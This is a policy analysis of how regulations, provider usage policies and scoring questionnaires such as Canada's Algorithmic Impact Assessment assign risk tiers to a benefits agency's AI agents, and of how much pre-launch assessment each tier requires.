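These regulations don't apply to a government benefits agency, but they would cover a private landlord's AI agent that rejected tenants by itself. They wouldn't cover an agent that prepared applications for a manager, provided the manager really did review them. Earlier drafts would also have covered technology that substantially assisted a human decision, but the regulator narrowed the definition after businesses objected that it was too broad.

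For state bodies, a separate California law requires an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. These include systems that assist or replace human discretionary decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The case-preparation agent would probably qualify because it assists the caseworker. California would then treat the agent as high-risk in a government office but might leave a very similar one at a private landlord outside its rules on automated decisions.

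Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have applied to AI that makes a consequential decision, such as one about access to essential government services, or is a substantial factor in making one. The Act defined a substantial factor as one that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering its outcome, and the case-preparation agent's flags would probably have met that definition. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement is narrower and applies from January 2027 to technology that materially influences a consequential decision. A deployer in Colorado should therefore confirm the current text before classifying an agent.

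### Categories in AI providers' contracts

A deployer that builds an agent on a commercial model agrees to the provider's usage policy, which can forbid a use that the law allows or permit it only with certain safeguards.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing, employment, credit, insurance and essential government services. The eligibility agent would therefore break the policy if it refused claims by itself. The case-preparation agent would probably comply, because a caseworker makes the decision. Human review matters far more under this policy than under the EU's list or M-25-21, where an agent can stay in the high-risk or high-impact category even if people review its work.

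Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 lists high-risk uses in areas such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing. When the model gives advice or helps make decisions that directly affect individuals in these areas, a qualified professional must review the output before it is final, and the deployer must disclose the use of AI. These requirements apply to consumer services but not to business-to-business tools.

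Anthropic's list includes financial eligibility and housing eligibility, so it very likely covers an agent that decides housing support, even though public benefits aren't a separate item. The list may affect the information agent more than the case-preparation agent. It includes legal guidance, and the information agent explains benefits law directly to the public, while the case-preparation agent works for staff. Read literally, the policy would require a professional to check each answer before the person asking saw it, which would defeat much of the agent's purpose. The agency should ask Anthropic how it interprets the policy before building anything.

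Providers can revise these policies, so the agency should keep a copy of the version it relied on and check for changes. It should also treat compliance as a minimum. Providers write their policies partly to limit their own legal and reputational risk, and permission to use a model is little indication of how often the finished agent will be wrong.

In the EU, a provider's documents can also affect the legal category. According to DLA Piper (2026), under the Commission's draft guidelines a broadly marketed general-purpose system is presumed to have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them. This gives providers a reason to exclude those purposes in their terms.

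A deployer that ignores such an exclusion could have to assess its most powerful agent with the least information. If the agency turns a general-purpose product into an eligibility agent, it takes on the provider's duties under the Act. The Act now requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless that provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

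### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test as though it covered the agency. For California's privacy regulations, it assumes a comparable decision by a private business.

| Test | Information agent | Case-preparation agent | Eligibility agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Probably outside | High-impact if a flag or draft is a principal basis for a decision or action | High-impact |
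| EU AI Act | Outside if it only explains the rules | Probably high-risk because of the flags; possibly exempt without them | High-risk |
| Canada's directive | Probably outside | In scope | In scope |
| California's privacy regulations | Outside | Outside if a person properly reviews the output | Covered |
| California's inventory law for state bodies | Probably outside | Probably high-risk | High-risk |
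| OpenAI's usage policies | Allowed | Allowed if the caseworker really reviews the case | Prohibited without human review |
| Anthropic's usage policy | May need professional review, as legal guidance | Probably outside, as a tool for staff | Probably needs professional review |

All seven tests cover the eligibility agent, at least when it acts alone. They give different results for the case-preparation agent because they set different thresholds for its influence. Canada's directive applies as soon as the agent supports a decision. M-25-21 applies only if the output is a principal basis for the decision, and California's privacy regulations apply only if there is little or no human involvement. The EU's test also depends on whether the agent evaluates the person.

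Canada's test seems the most useful for sorting agents by their authority over people. It covers an agent whose false flag leads a caseworker to refuse a valid claim, and the agency doesn't have to predict before launch how heavily caseworkers will rely on the agent. But it also covers a lot of fairly harmless support work. Canada can use such a wide entry test because departments then use a questionnaire to set the level of impact. A rule that imposed all its duties on everything it covered would need a narrower test.

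### Why regulators use categories anyway

Categories are quick to apply and hard to dispute. The agency can put the eligibility agent in the top class within minutes, and a manager who wants a faster launch can't easily claim that refusing benefits is a minor use. A claimant's lawyer or an auditor can check the classification without understanding how the model works.

Lists also help a central office that oversees many agencies. Friedler and Selbst (2025) argue in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the list of uses presumed to be high-impact gives agencies a common understanding of what counts. OMB's single technical office couldn't oversee thousands of uses itself, and its staff may not know much about medicine or benefits law, so it needs requirements that it can check agencies have met. Friedler contributed to the 2024 version of the memorandum, so she isn't a neutral judge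 of its design, but the practical argument is good.

Regulators also want to avoid requiring assessments for most systems. According to Modulos, a compliance software company, the Commission's draft describes Annex III as "an exhaustive list" that avoids unnecessary burdens for most AI systems. In the United States, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common uses collectively, including scheduling internal meetings, drafting documents and searching agency information. Agencies must still individually report any of these uses that are high-impact.

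### Cliffs and unlisted uses

Sorting by category is simple, but a small difference between two agents can greatly change the duties that apply. Suppose the agency builds two versions of the case-preparation agent for its 100,000 claims a year. One lists missing documents, and the other also marks claims whose figures don't match. Under the EU's rules, the first might be exempt, while the second would probably carry the full set of high-risk duties. The second is more dangerous, but the first can still delay a claim for months by wrongly reporting a document as missing.

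A sharp jump in requirements between categories also gives deployers a reason to describe an agent in words that keep it in the less demanding one. "Flags suspicious claims" might become "supports document quality". The agency can guard against this by classifying the actions in its inventory, which describe effects on people, rather than the product description.

Agents in the same category can operate at very different scales. An eligibility agent that decides 50 claims a year for a small hardship fund falls into the same EU class as one that decides 100,000, provided both benefits count as essential. None of the scope tests in the table includes a threshold for the number of people affected or a criterion for how easily someone can undo the effect.

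Some harmful uses don't appear on any list. For example, an agent that only updates the bank details of people who already receive benefits could fall outside the EU's benefits category, because it doesn't evaluate eligibility or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Yet one mistake could send a household's rent money to a stranger. M-25-21 is more likely to cover this agent, because OMB's list is not exhaustive and agencies must also apply the general definition. However, that flexibility leads to more argument about what the definition means.

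Lists also change for political reasons. Friedler and Selbst found that the 2025 memorandum dropped several uses listed in the 2024 version, including many in education. Removing those uses did not reduce the risk to rejected students. The definition of high-impact AI still covers access to education, so an agency may have to classify an admissions tool as high-impact anyway, but it no longer starts from a presumption that the tool is high-impact and has to be rebutted in writing.

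The benefits agency can sensibly let a category raise an agent's tier but never lower it. The eligibility agent can go straight into the top tier. The case-preparation agent should go at least into the middle tier, even where the local rule would exempt it, because its output can change a caseworker's decision, which several of these tests take into account. The information agent matches few categories, so the agency still has to set its tier by looking at how many people rely on its answers and how a wrong answer could harm them.

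## Scoring an agent's risk with a questionnaire

When categories don't settle an agent's tier, as with the information agent, a deployer can answer a fixed set of questions about the agent, score each answer and use the total to assign a tier. This works for any agent, including one whose use no regulator has listed. The result depends heavily on how many points each answer gets and how the questionnaire's designers combine them.

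Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a well-documented example. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire for every system under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It is designed for automated decisions in general, so it has no section on agents, but departments would have to complete it for both the case-preparation and eligibility agents.

### Canada's points and levels

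The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as it stood in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk. The answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
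| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning what the department does to manage the risk. They concern consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

The department divides its score by 169. A result of up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high). Higher levels have stricter requirements, for example on peer review and human involvement.

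Suppose an agent has a raw score of 90 out of 169, or 53.3%, which puts it at Level III. If the department also earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of the 77), it deducts 15% from the raw score. The agent's score then falls to 76.5, or 45.3%, which is Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would get no deduction and stay at Level III. The deduction only changes the level of systems that are a little above a boundary. For the boundary between Levels II and III, these are systems with raw scores from about 86 to 99.

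### Three published assessments

Departments publish their completed questionnaires, so anyone can check the sums. The three assessments below used version 0.10.0 of the tool. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set the maximums for the earlier questionnaire at 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation.

| System | Raw score | Share of 126 | Mitigation score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment Insurance recalculation model | 30 | 23.8% | 29 | I |
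| Work-permit tools | 52 | 41.3% | 35 | II |
| Federal pay assistant | 54, reduced to 46 | 42.9%, reduced to 36.5% | 38 | II |

*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), covers two tools that sort work-permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools follow rules that staff wrote and don't use machine learning. They determine that applicants with routine applications are eligible, but they can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision.

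IRCC answered that the stakes of these decisions are very high, which added 4 points. It rated the impact on applicants' rights, health and economic interests as little to none, mainly because the tools can only approve. That rating is fair for the people the tools approve, but less convincing for applicants whose cases the tools sort as complex, since they wait for full manual processing while routine cases move faster.

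PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, from the department that runs federal pay, covers an AI assistant for staff who work through a backlog of pay problems. The assistant summarises each case and recommends what to do, but the staff decide. It is close to the invented case-preparation agent, yet it scored 2 points more than the tools that themselves grant eligibility. Its 38 mitigation points earned the 15% deduction, which left the level unchanged. An earlier version of the assessment had 37 mitigation points, just above the threshold of 36.8.

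Some of PSPC's questionnaire answers about the pay assistant are odd. PSPC rated the impact on health and well-being as moderate because staff would have less repetitive work and more job satisfaction, so a benefit to employees added a point to the risk score. It rated the impact on people's economic interests as little to none, although the cases concern public servants' pay.

The lowest score comes from Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. Employment Insurance is Canada's unemployment benefit, and new information about an old claim can require staff to recalculate it. The department's model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or change nothing. Staff can close the "no change" claims without recalculating them, apart from random spot checks. The department says the model identifies these claims with 90% accuracy.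 In the worst case, the model predicts "no change" for a person who was entitled to more money.

Employment and Social Development Canada had already assessed a nearly identical model with version 0.9.1 of the questionnaire. The Open Government Portal gives release dates of June 2023 for that assessment and April 2024 for the later one. The earlier model scored 27 points and came out at Level II, while the later one scored 30 and came out at Level I, without the peer review and public notice that Level II requires. The same analyst completed both questionnaires, but several answers changed:

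- The first assessment said the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added 3 points. The second said it wasn't.
- The first said the model replaced a human decision. The second, answering a reworded question, described it as supporting an officer.
- The first said the model didn't connect to other IT systems. The second said it did, which added 4 points.

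If the department had given the same answer about public scrutiny the second time, the score would have been 33 points, or 26.2%, and the model would have been at Level II again. Two of the department's answers in the later assessment also contradict each other. It said in the risk section that the model connects to other systems, but it received a mitigation point for using information in a closed system with no connection to any other.

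### What the weights reward

The current weights give surprisingly little importance to what happens to a person. An agent with full marks for the decision (8 points) and its impact (52 points), and zero elsewhere, would score 60 points. That is 35.5% of the maximum, which is Level II, "moderate impact". To reach Level IV, it would also need at least 69 of the 109 points available for the project, system, algorithm and data.

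This case is artificial, because an agent that decides claims will always use personal data. The work-permit tools scored 22 points for data. If the same answers still carried the same points, an agent with those answers and the worst possible effects would score 82 points, or 48.5%. A few more points for something like public scrutiny would take it to Level III. But it would still be far below Level IV, and a good mitigation score would return it to Level II.

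In the published assessments, "little to no impact" on people's economic interests is worth 1 point and "moderate impact" is worth 2. If each further step also adds a point, "very high impact" is worth 4, so a devastating loss would score only 3 points more than a trivial one. Connecting the system to another IT system adds 4. Data and connections deserve some weight because they make leaks and errors more likely, and questions about them are easier to answer consistently. But they are weak measures of an agent's authority over people. In the Employment Insurance assessment, 18 of the 30 points came from data and only 9 from impact.

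The 2026 tool gives slightly less weight to people than its predecessor. The decision and its impact could account for 49 of the earlier tool's 126 points, or 38.9%, compared with 35.5% now. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which sets out the new wording, drops the question on whether the stakes are very high but adds a useful one about the impact of wrongly including or overlooking someone.

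It also includes a question on what proportion of clients the system will apply to, but the answer doesn't show how many people that is. A hardship fund with 50 claims a year and the benefits agency with 100,000 would both answer "100%".

The mitigation deduction causes a different problem by mixing inherent risk with residual risk. A department can earn mitigation points by consulting its communications staff, keeping a log of changes or publishing a description of its data checks. These measures help auditors and may prevent some errors, but a household that the agent wrongly refuses still loses just as much. At the design stage, many of the questions are about what the department *will* do, so a first score can include credit for safeguards that are only planned. The benefits agency should set the tier from the raw score and count safeguards later, when it judges whether the remaining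 risk is acceptable.

### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but not for the risk questions, where a danger nobody has looked into counts as small.

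Suppose the agent with 90 points comes from a vendor that won't explain the agent's training data or how it reaches its outputs. If five answers worth 4 points each become unknown and score zero, the total falls to 70 points, or 41.4%, and the agent drops from Level III to Level II because the department knows less about it.

The instruction is defensible for the first assessment, which departments complete at the beginning of the design phase, when many answers don't exist yet. If every unknown scored the maximum, almost any new project would start at a high level, and the first score would be nearly useless for planning. But the instruction also applies to the second assessment, which departments complete before the system goes into production, when they should know what they are about to launch.

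The 2025 wording handles a few questions better. For example, a department can answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data contains biases that could lead to discrimination, but it must explain why. A reviewer can follow up on that answer, but can't tell from a low score whether the department checked or guessed. The benefits agency could accept unknowns at the design stage, then give any that remain the highest score before launch. That would also give vendors a reason to answer the agency's questions.

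### Scoring tools made for agents

#### TrustX

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- how it acts: autonomy, scope of its decisions, authority to act, and whether errors can build up over time
- how far a failure spreads: the systems it can reach, how many people or departments a failure affects, whether anyone can undo its actions, and its control over other agents
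- what it does with information: memory, sensitivity of the data, harm from combining data, and routes by which data can leave

A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does full autonomy. If there are no 3s, a single 2 puts it in the medium tier, and only an agent that scores 1 on every dimension is low-risk. The framework also averages the scores, with a cutoff of 1.5 between low and medium, but the average can't change the tier. It can only reach 1.5 if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, which already rules out the low tier.

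The rule is strict, but the example scores show how much still depends on the person answering. The rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", yet Liu and colleagues give a type of agent that executes purchases, payments, claims and approvals a 1 for authority to act, the score for a read-only or advisory system. They also treat its actions as fully reversible. This puts it in the medium tier, below a decision-support agent that answers questions, which gets a 3 for sensitive data. The scores are illustrative, and correcting the authority score would move the payments agent to the top tier. But a busy project team could score an agent this way too, since the people who wrote the rubric did.

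All three agents at the benefits agency would probably be high-risk under this framework. The eligibility agent can execute transactions, the case-preparation agent reads regulated personal data, and the information agent serves the public, which scores 3 for the reach of a failure. Four of the paper's seven examples are in the high tier and none is in the low tier. The framework would therefore do little to help a deployer concentrate its effort on its most powerful agents.

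#### The Recursive Governance formula

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for agents in financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact of the worst error, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools. A tool that only reads internal data counts for 0.5, and one that can make an irreversible change counts for 5. T can't exceed 20, so the highest possible R is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Tier 1, the highest, starts at 28.5, Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and anything lower is Tier 3.

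The first three rows below apply the formula to the benefits agency. The last row covers a narrower eligibility agent whose only tool records decisions. Its refusals take effect after a waiting period unless a caseworker steps in.

| Agent | I | A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information agent | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3 (lowest) |
| Case-preparation agent | 5 | 4 | 6 | 14.4 | 3 (lowest) |
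| Eligibility agent | 10 | 5 | 16 | 36.4 | 1 (highest) |
| Narrower eligibility agent | 10 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 3 (lowest) |

The formula works well for the full eligibility agent, which would be in Tier 1 whatever tools it had. Its result for the agent in the last row is much more worrying. That agent has the highest possible impact, and a refusal goes out whenever a caseworker is too busy to stop it, but it lands in the same tier as the information agent and just below the case-preparation agent. An agent with A = 1 cannot score above 14, so requiring approval for every action always puts an agent in the lowest tier, however much harm it could do. An agent needs an A of at least 4 to reach the highest tier.

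Narayanan and Nagaraj designed the formula to avoid overrating an agent just because it has many tools. If a bank simply added the weight of every tool to I × A, an agent that searches internal logs with 60 read-only tools would score 32, despite having little impact and no autonomy. With the formula, it scores 9.2. They prove that tools alone can never lift an agent out of the lowest tier. This protection is sensible, but the formula has no matching protection against underrating an agent that could do serious harm.

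#### Dayos's three questions

Dayos sorted its IT support agent's tasks with only three questions, on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review the work.

The first two questions are close to what a benefits agency needs, if staff answer them for the claimant rather than for the computer system. Dayos also scored each type of request separately, so many password resets couldn't hide one dangerous security change. The benefits agency could likewise score "sends an acknowledgement" and "refuses a claim" separately, then give the whole agent the tier of its most serious action.

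The third question, about a safeguard, helps decide which tasks an agent may do by itself, which is how Dayos used it. But the answer shouldn't reduce the depth of the assessment, because the agency would still have to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

Three questions leave a lot out, including personal data and the number of people affected, but an experienced caseworker can answer all three and explain the answers to a manager. With 65 questions, it is much harder to see which answer determined the risk level.

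### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst answer

These tools combine answers in different ways, and the choice of method can matter more than the questions. The table applies a simple hypothetical questionnaire, which scores autonomy and harm to a person from 1 to 5 each, to the payment-suspending agent and the meeting scheduler from earlier, and to an assistant that drafts letters for caseworkers.

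| Agent | Harm | Autonomy | Sum | Product | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspends payments under a fixed procedure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Drafts letters for caseworkers | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Reschedules meetings by itself | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Adding up the answers gives all three agents the same score. A low answer keeps the total below the next tier, even though it subtracts nothing. The more questions a questionnaire asks about other things, the less a grave answer affects the total, and this dilutes the 60 points for decision and impact in Canada's tool. Adding is still useful when many small weaknesses, such as messy data, several suppliers and an unfamiliar task, together make an agent riskier.

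Multiplying ranks the agent that suspends payments below the one that drafts letters. Of the three rules, it lets a safe feature offset a dangerous one the most, since reducing autonomy from 5 to 1 removes four-fifths of the score. An autonomy level isn't a probability, so multiplying it by severity doesn't give the expected harm, which is the usual reason for multiplying. An agent at level 4 doesn't make twice as many mistakes as one at level 2, and an agent with little autonomy may make many by following a bad procedure exactly.

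Using the worst answer as the overall score stops low answers from offsetting high ones. The payment-suspending agent gets a 5 whatever its autonomy, but so does the meeting scheduler, because the rule treats high autonomy as seriously as the loss of someone's income. TrustX has this problem across twelve dimensions. A single careless answer can also raise or lower the overall score a lot.

The benefits agency would probably do best to set an agent's minimum tier by the worst answer to the questions about the affected person, which cover how bad an error would be and whether anyone can undo its effects. The agency can add up the remaining answers, such as those on data, complexity, autonomy and the number of people affected, and use the total to raise the tier but never to lower it. The meeting scheduler would then start in the lowest tier and the payment-suspending agent in the highest.

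The agency also has to decide which errors count. If it uses the worst thing that could conceivably happen, all three of its agents might be in the top tier, because even a wrong answer about a deadline can cost someone a benefit for good. It would do better to start from the error each agent is likely to make repeatedly:

- For the eligibility agent, this is a wrong refusal, which can cost a household its home. The agent belongs in the top tier.
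- For the case-preparation agent, it is a false flag, which can hold up a payment for months. The agency can pay most of the money later, so the middle tier is reasonable as a minimum.
- For the information agent, it is a wrong answer. Many people will discover the mistake when they apply or speak to a caseworker, so the agent can start in the lowest tier, unless it gives advice on deadlines that the agency can't waive.

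The agency should decide separately how to handle rare disasters. If the case-preparation agent could reveal a claimant's address to a violent former partner, the agency should either block the agent's access to those records or move the agent up a tier.

### Whether raters agree and scores predict harm

A score looks more precise than the judgement behind it. Kaye interviewed two of the officials who oversee Canada's assessment for *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. They set the points for a question by considering how significant it is compared with the others. This is a reasonable way to begin, but the weights reflect officials' views about risk, not a record of which systems harmed people.

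The officials also told Kaye that the quality of assessments varies, though it has improved. IT departments often ran the early ones, and their staff may not know much about human rights or administrative law. Assessments get better when lawyers and experts in the service take part, so the answers may depend partly on who does the assessment.

The two Employment Insurance assessments also suggest that scoring can be inconsistent, because one analyst gave different answers about very similar models. This evidence is weak, though, because the questionnaire had changed and the second model was for continuing use rather than a single batch of old claims. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their dimensions differently. Their own examples include customer-facing question-and-answer agents that score 1 for the reach of a failure, although the rubric gives public-facing systems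 a 3. Measuring agreement properly would require several teams to score the same agent without seeing each other's answers.

Testing whether scores predict harm would take longer, because it means comparing them with records from after launch, such as successful appeals, complaints and repayments. Canada's levels might not vary enough for this. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question from a member of parliament, lists the seven assessments the department had published by then. All seven came out at Level II, even though they cover systems as different as a visa triage model, a tool for privately sponsored refugee applications and an "integrity trends" analysis tool. The systems may really be similar in risk, but identical levels can't show which one is more likely to harm an applicant, so the raw scores would be more useful.

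Narayanan and Nagaraj test their framework on a simulated inventory of 17 agents. The simulation shows how a failure in one agent would block the agents that depend on it. It doesn't test the tiers against real harm, because the agents and their impact scores are invented.

Published scores are still useful to outsiders. Kaye reports that the assessments are the main public source of information for one Canadian immigration lawyer's clients about the systems that affect their cases. The clients can disagree with an answer such as "little to no impact" because the department had to write it down and explain it.

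The benefits agency can check its scoring with little effort by having two groups use the same inventory to score each agent independently, then compare their answers. At least one group should include caseworkers. If the groups choose different tiers, the agency should use the higher one until they settle the disagreement.

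## Deciding how much assessment each tier needs

A tier is useful only if it changes what the deployer does before launch. As an agent's authority grows, the deployer should test it more thoroughly, find a more independent reviewer, consult more of the people it could affect, get sign-off from someone more senior, run a longer trial and publish more.

Testing more cases finds rarer faults. Suppose the eligibility agent wrongly refuses every claim that involves an unusual type of tenancy, which appears in 1 claim in 500. A random sample of 100 past claims has an 82% chance of containing no such claim, while a sample of 2,000 has a 2% chance. If the agency missed the fault, the agent would wrongly refuse about 200 households a year. The extra 1,900 tests wouldn't be worth the time for an agent that schedules meetings.

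The project team is a poor judge of its own agent because it wants to launch and shares the assumptions behind the design. An outside reviewer has less to lose by objecting. Claimants and advice workers can point out situations that the team and the reviewer have missed, such as a couple who still share a bank account after separating. Whoever accepts the risk must be senior enough to refuse it. The head of the agency can delay a launch for three months, which a project manager with a backlog to clear may not be able to do.

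A trial has to last long enough for harm to show. If appeals take four months, a two-week trial of the eligibility agent will end before any wrongly refused claimant has won an appeal. Even a long trial may cover too few cases. At a hardship fund with 50 claims a year, a six-month trial would cover only about 25, far too few to measure an error rate of 1%, so the fund would do better to have a caseworker check every decision.

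### The minimum for every agent

Some steps shouldn't depend on the tier. Canada's baseline duties apply at every level, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives as examples consulting the department's lawyers before development, testing and monitoring outcomes, and offering people a way to challenge decisions. A benefits agency could require these steps for every agent, however weak its powers:

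- an inventory of what the agent can do to people, with a technical control behind each limit
- a named owner who can switch the agent off and has tried doing so
- a legal, privacy and security check
- a test on realistic cases, aimed at the error the agent is most likely to repeat
- a notice telling people that the agency uses AI
- a way to reach a member of staff who can correct a mistake
- a date for looking at the agent again

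Assessing a meeting scheduler might take an afternoon. Assessing the information agent would take several days, mostly because caseworkers would have to check its answers.

An alternative is to exempt some systems completely. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* list algorithmic decision-making systems that always need an impact assessment in one annex and systems that need none in another. Exemptions save work, but someone still has to find out what an agent can do before exempting it, and finding that out is a large part of a minimum assessment.

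Fairly modest tools get assessments in practice. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) presents the published assessment of a tool that searches approved policies for answers to pay advisers' questions and summarises the answers with links to the originals. The tool resembles the information agent, except that its users are trained staff, who are more likely than a claimant to spot a wrong answer.

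### Canada's requirements, level by level

Appendix C of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making shows how requirements can rise with the level of impact. The table is based on the draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, so a department should check the final wording before relying on these details.

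| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert; the department publishes the review or a plain-language summary | As Level II | At least two qualified experts, with the same publication |
| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever the department delivers the service | As Level I | As Level I, and the notice directs clients to the published explanation | As Level III |
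| Explanation | A published account of how the system works in general | Also a personal explanation for anyone refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | The system can decide without direct human involvement; staff check quality and can override it | As Level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the programme | As Level I | Deputy Head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

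At Level II and above, departments must also analyse how the system might affect different groups of people. At Level III and above, staff need recurring training on the technology and how to use it.

The draft raised the minimum considerably. Under the earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Level I required no notice or training, and neither Level I nor Level II required approval from any particular official. A department could also publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The draft removed that option, which seems right, since a journal's referees would judge the paper rather than the department's readiness to launch.

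The boundary between Levels II and III matters most to a claimant, because a human must make the final decision only at Level III and above. This makes the weaknesses in Canada's scoring more serious, since mitigation points can move an agent from Level III down to Level II, where it could refuse claims by itself. Some of those points come from paperwork, which would help a wrongly refused household less than the caseworker whom Level II makes optional.

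#### What peer review involves

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for reviewers with at least five years' relevant experience, though a department may accept a combination of education and experience instead. It also covers conflicts of interest, including earlier work on the system and payment for the review. The guide advises departments to choose outside reviewers and to be careful about reviewing each other's work. At Levels II and III, several reviewers can combine their findings in one report. Level IV requires at least two independent reports, so the review doesn't depend on one person's judgment.

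The reviewer first checks the answers to the impact questionnaire. If any need correcting, the review stops until the department has dealt with the discrepancies, because the level determines everything else. This helps catch careless scoring, but it misses agents wrongly placed at Level I, because agents at that level get no peer review.

Reviewers assess the department's evidence but may not reproduce the results. If the claims used to test the eligibility agent left out people without a fixed address, a good reviewer might notice the gap, but the agency would still have to run the missing tests. The review therefore has to start early enough for the agency to act on it.

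### The minimum practices in M-25-21

The US memorandum has no ladder of levels. A high-impact use needs all seven of its minimum practices, while other uses need none of them, although general federal rules on matters such as privacy still apply. OMB requires agencies to:

1. test the AI before launch in a way that reflects expected real-world results
2. complete an impact assessment
3. monitor performance and look for harmful effects after launch
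4. train and assess the staff who operate the AI
5. provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm
6. give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

An agency that can't see a vendor's model or code must still test the product. It can send queries and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The first method is safer for the eligibility agent because the vendor, whose sale depends on the result, doesn't run the test.

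The impact assessment covers the AI's purpose and expected benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It also needs a schedule for reassessment, comments from an independent reviewer, and the signature of the person accepting the risk. The reviewer must not have helped develop the AI but works at the same agency, so the review is less independent than Canada's guide recommends.

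The two governments also differ on who should accept the risk. OMB wants trained and accountable officials to do so "at the lowest appropriate level", while at Level IV, Canada's draft moves the decision up to ministers. Approval lower down is quicker, and the official may know the service better. But the benefits agency shouldn't read "appropriate" as letting a project manager accept the eligibility agent's risk, since that manager may also have promised to clear the backlog.

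#### Deadline, pilots and waivers

OMB issued the memorandum on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies 365 days to document that their high-impact uses followed the practices. An agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. It must be ready to report its documentation to OMB, but the memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish each impact assessment, so outsiders may struggle to check whether it met the deadline.

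Certified pilots are exempt from the practices, but the agency must keep a central record of each certification. Where people can opt in or out, it must also give them enough notice to make an informed choice.

OMB requires a pilot to be limited in scale and duration but sets no figure for either. A three-month pilot of the eligibility agent on 5% of claims would cover 1,250 claims, and a 1% rate of wrong refusals would affect about 12 households. If caseworkers decided those claims as usual and the agency compared their decisions with the agent's, it would still learn the error rate without anyone losing a payment because of the agent.

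A waiver lets an agency launch or keep using a high-impact system without one or more of the practices. Based on a risk assessment of that system, the chief AI officer must personally decide, in writing, that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical agency operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and reassess it if conditions change significantly.

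The first ground is easy to defend. If a manual check delayed emergency payments by a week, dropping it might protect more people than keeping it. The second ground is more worrying because it concerns the agency's operations rather than the people affected. An agency with a large backlog could argue that human review of refusals was an unacceptable obstacle, even though staff might stop noticing the agent's mistakes precisely when there is a backlog.

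Outsiders can follow waivers more easily than ordinary compliance. As far as law and government policy allow, each agency must publish a summary and justification of every waiver, or state that it has none. A count of waivers would mean little by itself, since waiving a feedback form and waiving the right to human review would each count as one waiver.

### Estimating the expected harm

A short calculation can show where more assessment would help most:

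expected harm = people affected × error rate × harm per error × (1 − share undone)

The benefits agency could measure harm in weeks that an entitled household goes without its benefit, and count a lost home as many such weeks. The share undone is the fraction of that harm that a later correction repairs. Back payments, for example, would repay the missing money but not the interest on a loan the household took out in the meantime. The figures below are invented. They leave out the effect of safeguards, so they describe inherent risk.

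| Agent | People a year | Harmful errors | Weeks lost per error | Share undone | Expected harm in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information agent | 100,000 | 0.5% | 4 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Case-preparation agent | 100,000 | 1% | 12 | 50% | 6,000 |
| Eligibility agent | 100,000 | 1% | 40 | 25% | 30,000 |

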